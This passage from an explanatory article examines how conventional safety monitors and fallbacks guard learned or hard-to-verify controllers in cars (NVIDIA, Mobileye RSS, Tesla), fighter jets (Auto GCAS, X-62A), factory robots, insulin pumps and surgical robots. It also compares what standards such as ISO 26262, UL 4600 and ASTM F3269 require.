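Some of the safety claims go further than the certificates behind them. According to TechInformed, Huang claimed that he knew of no other self-driving system with safety certification for all of its code, its chip and the system as a whole. NVIDIA's own list is narrower. The testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and operating system, and TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. These are useful checks on how engineers built the software and how it handles faults, but they don't establish that the network drives safely or that the classical stack catches its mistakes. When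 NVIDIA launched its safety programme, Marco Pavone, who leads its research on self-driving, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification".

The CLA also earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. According to NVIDIA, the car's active safety features, which help avoid accidents, contributed to the score. The rating is evidence that the car's protective functions work, but it doesn't show how well the network handles a drive across town.

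There is little evidence about complete drives. Christoph von Hugo, head of active safety at Mercedes, told heise online that a pre-production version had made the right decision 90% of the time in a test in Stuttgart, almost a year before the planned launch. The figure doesn't show how many of the network's mistakes the classical stack had already corrected. In October 2026, La Rocco, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, reported a city drive in which the driver never had to take over, although the car once turned right so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around it. La Rocco also noticed some braking for no visible reason. A cautious monitor could be expected to cause this, but the network could have caused it too.

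The driver is therefore still the last fallback. Rivers (2026) explains in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S* that the driver has to stay attentive and be ready to take over at any moment. Mercedes planned to open the system to Californian customers in late 2026, and to selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich at about the same time. Dickmann (2026) reports that the system complies with the updated United Nations rules for driver assistance, which take effect in Europe and other participating countries in January 2027.

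### Mobileye's rules and their critics

Mobileye, which supplies cameras and driving software to carmakers, has published much more about its safety rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). There are five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, give way even to drivers who wrongly take the right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Mobileye uses RSS in its driving software, including a hands-free system in cars from the Chinese maker Zeekr.

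The first rule is the braking-distance rule. Its full version also lets the follower accelerate at up to a during the reaction time ρ:

gap ≥ v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)²/(2b₂) − v₁²/(2b₁)

As before, v₁ is the leader's speed and b₁ is the hardest it can brake, while v₂ is the follower's speed and b₂ is the braking it can be relied on to achieve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved what follows from the formula but left regulators and society to choose the parameter values.

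Whether the rule is usable depends on the values chosen. The earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, with the follower accelerating at up to 2 m/s², gave a gap of about 55 metres, or 1.8 seconds. That is close to the two-second rule that many learner drivers are taught. With a reaction time of one second, an acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s² and a follower that can count on braking at only 4 m/s², the gap grows to 116 metres, or almost four seconds. Other drivers would constantly move into a gap that long. Taken literally, RSS would require the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more each time until it had restored the gap, which could cause the rear-end crashes RSS is meant to prevent.

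The 2022 edition of IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists which behaviours of other road users a safety model must assume limits for in common traffic situations, such as how hard the car in front may brake or how fast a pedestrian may walk. It doesn't prescribe the limits or a formula. Two cars can follow the standard and keep very different distances, so a buyer or regulator still has to ask what limits each car uses.

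Koopman and colleagues raised the objections about ice, slopes and unequal brakes discussed earlier. Another objection is that RSS aims only to keep the car from causing a crash, as its rules define blame. A car can obey all five rules and still be in a crash that another driver causes. No car can reasonably be expected to avoid every such crash, but passengers care about being hurt as well as about who was at fault.

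NVIDIA published its own formal model, the Safety Force Field, in 2019, and Mobileye accused NVIDIA of copying RSS. NVIDIA doesn't mention either model in its announcement of the CLA system.

### Developers who rely on the network alone

Some companies think such a wrapper is unnecessary or even harmful. *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Tesla relies exclusively on end-to-end networks, while Waymo combines learned and conventional software. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued in 2025 that many driving decisions are too subtle to write down. A driver may cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle if the road ahead is clearly empty. A rule against crossing the line would forbid that, and adding an exception for puddles would mean adding others for branches, potholes and parked vans.

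Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve needs one large model that adapts quickly, because it wants to supply many manufacturers and can't afford a separate network for each application. Hand-written rules for each country and car would make that harder.

The puddle is a good argument against rules about lanes but not against rules about collisions, because a monitor that checks only whether the car can still avoid an oncoming vehicle would let it go round the puddle. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) takes this approach. Its guard turns each traffic-safety rule into a single limit on throttle, brake or steering, and it can be attached to any network that provides the necessary information about the scene. But the guard then depends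 on the network's own perception, so it may also miss an object that the network overlooks.

No one has shown that a network alone is safe enough, either. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that public evidence consists mostly of benchmark results and concludes that practical systems will probably need something that monitors or constrains the learned planner while the car is driving. Hawkins reports that Tesla's system has covered more than 8.5 billion miles and has been implicated in incidents with 23 injuries and at least two deaths. Those numbers don't show whether the network would be safe enough alone, because human drivers were supervising it and nobody knows how many crashes they prevented. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that drivers had to take over about as often in NVIDIA's system as in Tesla's. If so, NVIDIA's classical stack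 hasn't made the car noticeably more awkward to supervise, but takeovers are a poor measure of rare crashes.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter jets has the best record of any wrapper that takes control away from the controller it guards. Here that controller is a human pilot, who is as hard to verify as a neural network. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

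The system works much like the monitor and fallback of a Simplex architecture:

1. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS and looks up the surrounding ground in a digital terrain map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, at about five times the force of gravity.
3. If that path stays clear of the ground by a set margin, the pilot keeps control.
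4. If the margin is about to disappear, the system flies the recovery itself and then gives control back.

The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, says the recovery starts "at the last instant". The designers limited nuisance activations by starting it this late. Their first requirement was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

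A rough calculation shows how late the system can act. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s descends 100 metres every second. Once it is upright and pulling up at five times gravity, it follows a curve with a radius of about v²/(4g), or 1,020 metres, and loses about 140 more metres before it is level. If the system acted three seconds earlier than necessary, it would interrupt dives 300 metres higher, where a competent pilot still has plenty of room to recover.

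The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months (Air & Space Forces Magazine). In 2016, it recovered an aircraft whose pilot had passed out, the fourth confirmed save (Jackman, 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*). Lockheed Martin now credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (*Auto GCAS*). That is already more than the 10 people the Air Force had expected it to save over the F-16's remaining life, along with 14 aircraft (DefenceTalk). The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019.

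Each save is strong evidence by itself, because investigators can replay the flight data and see that the aircraft would have hit the ground. But a count of saves doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out needless recoveries and any crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system could prevent 98% of these deadly F-16 crashes.

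Auto GCAS has several advantages that a safeguard in a car lacks. The ground doesn't move and a map shows where it is, so the system doesn't have to recognise anything with a camera. Pulling up is nearly always safe. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the system. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX had neither a dependable source of information nor a harmless fallback. A companion system for avoiding other aircraft, which its developers have combined with Auto GCAS, is harder to build because other aircraft move.

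### AI pilots and the ASTM standard

In 2023, AI agents trained partly by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the programme. The X-62A was built to test experimental control software. Its monitors disconnect that software if the aircraft exceeds preset limits, and the ordinary flight controls and a safety pilot take over.

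DARPA reported that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during a dogfight. The flights show that a wrapper lets engineers change a learned controller quickly and still fly it with people on board. They are weak evidence about the controller itself, because if each flight counts as one trial, the rule of three only puts the takeover rate below about 14% per flight, and that assumes the software stayed the same.

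ASTM F3269, a civil standard first published in 2017 for drones and broadened in 2021 to other aircraft, describes the same arrangement for "complex functions" that engineers can't certify in the usual way. It surrounds the complex function with trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. Engineers must develop these parts as carefully as the hazard requires, but may develop the complex function less carefully. The input manager is a sensible addition, since most of the sensing-related accidents discussed began with bad data or a misinterpretation of it.

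### Robots that work near people

In factories, the usual wrapper around a robot arm is speed and separation monitoring. Laser scanners or other certified sensors measure how close people are, and a safety controller slows or stops the arm before anyone can reach it. This controller is separate from the software that plans the arm's movements, so it works the same way if a neural network does the planning.

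The minimum distance is the sum of five parts. Suppose the system needs 0.1 seconds to react and the arm, moving at 1.5 m/s, needs another 0.4 seconds to stop. The standard assumption is that a person walks at 1.6 m/s.

- The person walks 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m before the arm has stopped.
- The arm moves 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m before it starts to brake.
- It moves about another 0.3 m while braking.
- The person may reach 0.85 m past the point where the scanner detects them.
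- Measurement errors add, say, 0.1 m.

The arm must therefore begin to stop when a person is 2.2 metres away. Like the braking-distance rule, this calculation covers every behaviour within the stated limits, but it fails if someone runs. People find such robots slow because, in a busy workshop, somebody is often within 2.2 metres.

Another method lets the arm touch people but limits the force it applies. The limits come from experiments on pain, for example 65 newtons for pressing against the face and 140 newtons for the hand. They depend on the shape of the contact, so an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous when it holds a knife.

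In 2025, ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, received its first full revision since 2011. It now includes the rules for working near people, previously in a separate technical specification, and states how reliable individual safety functions have to be. The 2011 edition normally required less than one dangerous failure per million hours from the safety-related control system. The revision also uses "collaborative" to describe only a complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the layout of the workplace, and no longer a robot by itself.

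European law gives manufacturers a further reason to use conventional controllers for safety functions. Under the Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027, an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. If a manufacturer uses a neural network to plan a robot arm's movements and a conventional controller to stop the arm, it avoids that requirement for the stopping function.

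Both the standard and the usual practice suit machines that are safe when they stop. A humanoid robot may fall over if it stops, and ISO has been working on a separate standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, is using NVIDIA hardware and software to build a system that detects nearby people.

### Insulin pumps

An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. Most pumps use conventional algorithms inside fixed limits. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, predicts glucose half an hour ahead. It reduces the background supply of insulin if the prediction falls below 112.5 mg/dL and stops it below 70. It can add a correction dose when glucose is heading too high, but at most once an hour and at only 60% of what the usual formula gives.

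The limits guard more against too much insulin than too little because excess insulin can't be removed from the body, whereas too little usually leaves time to react. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared 112 people using Control-IQ with 56 using a pump without automatic control. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose. One person in the Control-IQ group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, so limiting insulin also carries a risk.

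A neural network has also controlled insulin delivery in people. In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model of the patient. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each controller for 20 hours, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original controller, and below the range 2.0% and 1.8% of the time, respectively. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which is useful in a small battery-powered device.

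Given the same inputs, the two controllers differed by 0.031 units of insulin per hour on average. That is small, but the largest difference could be much greater. The 300 hours without a serious adverse event are only enough evidence for a rate below one per 100 hours. Fixed dose limits around the network would restrict the harm from a single bad output. They would help less against a long series of slightly excessive doses unless the monitor also tracked the insulin still active in the body.

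Here the network replaced a trusted controller that already worked, so engineers know what its output should be in every situation. A controller trained on rewards has no such reference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tried one on 16 hospital patients, and doctors reviewed the doses it suggested. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no control group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway, so it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to the software.

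IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for devices that automatically control a bodily function, requires manufacturers to consider a fallback mode. For a pump, this is usually the fixed background dose. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-based devices submit a plan for future updates. If it approves the plan, they can retrain the software within the plan's bounds without a new application for each version. A wrapper with fixed limits makes such a plan easier to justify.

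### Surgical robots

Motion limits in surgery are older than learned controllers. In the Mako system for joint replacement, a surgeon guides a cutting tool held by a robot arm. Before the operation, the team uses a scan to plan which bone to remove. The arm moves freely inside that volume, but at its edge the arm resists or the saw stops. Engineers call such a boundary an active constraint, and it acts as a safety filter around a human controller.

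An early randomised trial tested the idea with a similar robot, the Acrobot. Cobb, Henckel and colleagues (2006), in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, found that all 13 knees in the robot group were within 2 degrees of the planned alignment, compared with 6 of 15 in conventional surgery. The trial was small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The trial measured accuracy and was not designed to detect rare injuries.

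The boundary is only as accurate as the match between the scan and the patient. The robot locates the leg using trackers fixed to the bone, so if a tracker comes loose, the boundary moves with it. Keeping the boundary accurate is harder in soft tissue, because organs shift and stretch during surgery and soon stop matching the scan.

Learned controllers are making progress in surgery. *SRT-H*, by Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes a system that successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon steering it. The organs were outside the body, so there was no bleeding or movement from breathing. A safeguard for a living patient would have to locate the bile duct, which is much of what the network itself has to learn. A conventional controller can still limit the force, speed and depth of the instruments, which prevents gross injuries but doesn't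 stop the system from cutting the wrong vessel.

### What the standards ask for

No major standard accepts a learned component solely because a conventional one guards it, but the standards differ in what the guard allows engineers to leave out.

| Standard or guidance | Edition | What it covers | What a conventional guard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in a car's electronics and software | The guard can carry the strictest requirements if it is independent |
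| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Harm without any fault, such as a missed pedestrian | The guard can reduce the risk, but engineers must also examine its own blind spots and false activations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI components in cars | The guard supports the safety argument but doesn't replace evidence about data and training |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | The developer must argue that the guard works, and check this in service |
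| ASTM F3269 | 2021 | Aircraft functions too complex to certify as usual | The whole method depends on the guard |
| EASA concept paper on machine learning | 2024 | Learned components in aviation | Monitoring helps, but the learned component still needs its own evidence |

ISO 26262 is the most explicit in allowing a trusted component to make up for an untrusted one. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets engineers divide a requirement between two independent components. In one permitted division, one component must meet grade D while the other needs only ordinary quality management. A car could therefore use a neural network with no safety grade, guarded by a monitor that meets grade D.

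Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because the division isn't valid if the monitor shares the network's camera, power supply or perception software. The monitor must also be able to meet the requirement on its own. It can do so for "never accelerate harder than 3 m/s²" but not for "never hit a pedestrian", because no conventional detector recognises pedestrians reliably enough for grade D. The more a requirement depends on understanding the scene, the less of it engineers can shift from the network to the monitor.

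ISO 26262 deals only with faults, but a network that overlooks a pedestrian in unusual clothing may be working as built. ISO 21448 covers such failures. Under it, engineers look for the conditions that trigger them, reduce the risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably small, including the risk from situations nobody anticipated. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the network itself, such as how engineers choose its training data and what they do when its performance changes in service. As a publicly available specification, it has a lower status than a full ISO standard, and ISO must review it within three years of publication.

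UL 4600 is a long list of topics that a safety case must address. It sets no pass mark, and a company may use any architecture it can justify. Developers must also define measurements that would show in service that an assumption was wrong, such as how often cars ahead brake harder than the model allows. This requirement suits trusted models well, because their weak point is their assumptions. The standard doesn't apply to the CLA, because its driver supervises the system.

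Under DO-178C, the usual software standard in aviation, engineers trace every line of code to a requirement, which can't be done with the weights of a network. Aviation guidance on dividing requirements between independent parts of a system is similar to the rule in ISO 26262, but stricter. When a failure would be catastrophic and one part meets level A, the highest, the other part that protects against the failure normally has to meet at least level C. A learned controller therefore needs some assurance of its own even if its monitor is perfect, unless the applicant and the authority agree on another method, such as ASTM F3269.

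The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper in 2024 and its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The concept paper covers networks that are trained on examples and stay fixed after approval. It defers reinforcement learning, so it excludes many of the controllers discussed here. The US Federal Aviation Administration set out a similar step-by-step approach in a 2024 roadmap. The roadmap also distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in flight. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has spent several years drafting ARP6983, a more detailed process for certifying machine learning.
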